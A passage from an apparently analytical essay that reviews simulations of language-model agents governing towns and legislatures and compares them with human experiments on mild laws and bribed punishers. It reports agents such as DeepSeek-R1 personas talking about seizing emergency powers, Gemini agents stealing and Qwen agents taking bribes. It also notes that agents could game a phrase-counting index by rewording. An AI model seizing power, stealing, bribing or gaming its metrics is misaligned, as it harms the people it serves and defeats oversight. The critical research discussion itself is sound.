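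However, the researchers had told the agents to play flawed characters. Their personas include traumas, hidden agendas and conditions under which they would abandon their principles. One core belief is that "power is the only currency that matters", and some characters lose their composure at the words "emergency powers". A politician with this background can be expected to talk about seizing power in a crisis, so the score of 1.85 is weak evidence of what DeepSeek-R1 would do in office without such a persona.

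The reductions are more informative, because the characters were meant to be equally flawed in every version. They suggest a second set of instructions can counteract the first. But the charter's instructions to include the opposition and avoid manipulating procedures are close to an instruction not to say what the index counts. Politicians could follow them by changing their wording while pursuing the same ends. The charter also came with stricter rules, including a supermajority for procedural changes and a possible veto by the program, so the effect may not be due to the principles alone.

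The mediator could likewise lower the score by replacing some of the politicians' speeches with its own restrained summaries. Comparing who gained from the policies under each system would be better evidence about capture than counting phrases. Karten and colleagues' tax simulation at least measured how each worker fared.

The results table gives averages over several runs, but the published configuration specifies one run per version. The researchers planned 12 combinations of electoral system, charter and debate format but report figures for only three. None of the three pairs the mediator with the weaker charter, so we can't tell what the mediator would achieve alone. The sample debate meant to show the charter and mediator working together comes from a file labelled as using the weaker charter. If the label is right, the mediator produced the compromise in that debate without the charter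 in the politicians' prompts.

### Mild laws and bribed punishers

Experiments with people test evasion and capture more directly, because breaking a rule or taking a bribe changes what participants earn. In *Achieving Compliance When Legal Sanctions Are Non-Deterrent* (2006), Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld used a public goods game to compare no law, severe laws, and "mild" laws, whose penalties are too small to make a selfish person obey.

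A mild law did not achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when groups voted for it themselves. People who saw their group adopt the law expected more cooperation from the others, and people tended to obey when they expected many others to obey.

More cooperative people may have voted for the law, but Dal Bó and colleagues' later experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Together, the two studies are good evidence that people evade a weak rule less when their group has chosen it.

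No experiment has compared how well language-model agents comply with rules they voted for and with the same rules imposed on them. The Claude agents in *Emergence World* wrote many of their own laws, but the researchers neither measured compliance with them nor imposed the same laws on another town. Niranjani and colleagues also didn't give their agents' self-written rules to groups that hadn't voted on them. An inexpensive test would let some groups vote for a small fine and impose the same fine on others, with identical wording in both sets of prompts. If the wording differed, any difference in compliance might come from telling agents that their group had chosen the rule, rather than from the vote itself.

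Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2017) studied capture in *Corrupting Cooperation and How Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire*. In their version of the public goods game, one player is a leader who can punish the others, and the others can offer the leader bribes. A free rider can then pay the leader instead of contributing, and the leader can profit by not punishing free riders.

The possibility of bribery reduced contributions by 25%. Giving leaders more power to punish normally raises contributions, but it lowered them when bribery was possible, probably because a leader with more power to punish can demand a larger bribe for not punishing. People who had grown up in more corrupt societies were more likely to accept bribes.

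Muthukrishna and colleagues also tried two remedies: making leaders' behavior visible and giving leaders a stake in the public good. Both helped under some conditions, but they reduced contributions even further when leaders were weak and the public good offered poor returns. Transparency may have failed because people who see others paying bribes conclude that bribery is normal.

The model experiments have nothing equivalent. In most of them, the program collects the fines and can't be bribed. Agents in *Emergence World* offered one another bribes, but none of them had the power to enforce the law. Vedanta and Kumaraguru's officials had formal powers, but a bribe in their simulation is an event in a story, with no fixed effect on anyone's payoff.

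Emergence AI's town and the simulated governments and legislature had no human comparison groups, so we don't know whether people given the same prompts would have stolen less than Gemini or taken fewer bribes than Qwen. People would probably have noticed that theft in the town went unpunished.
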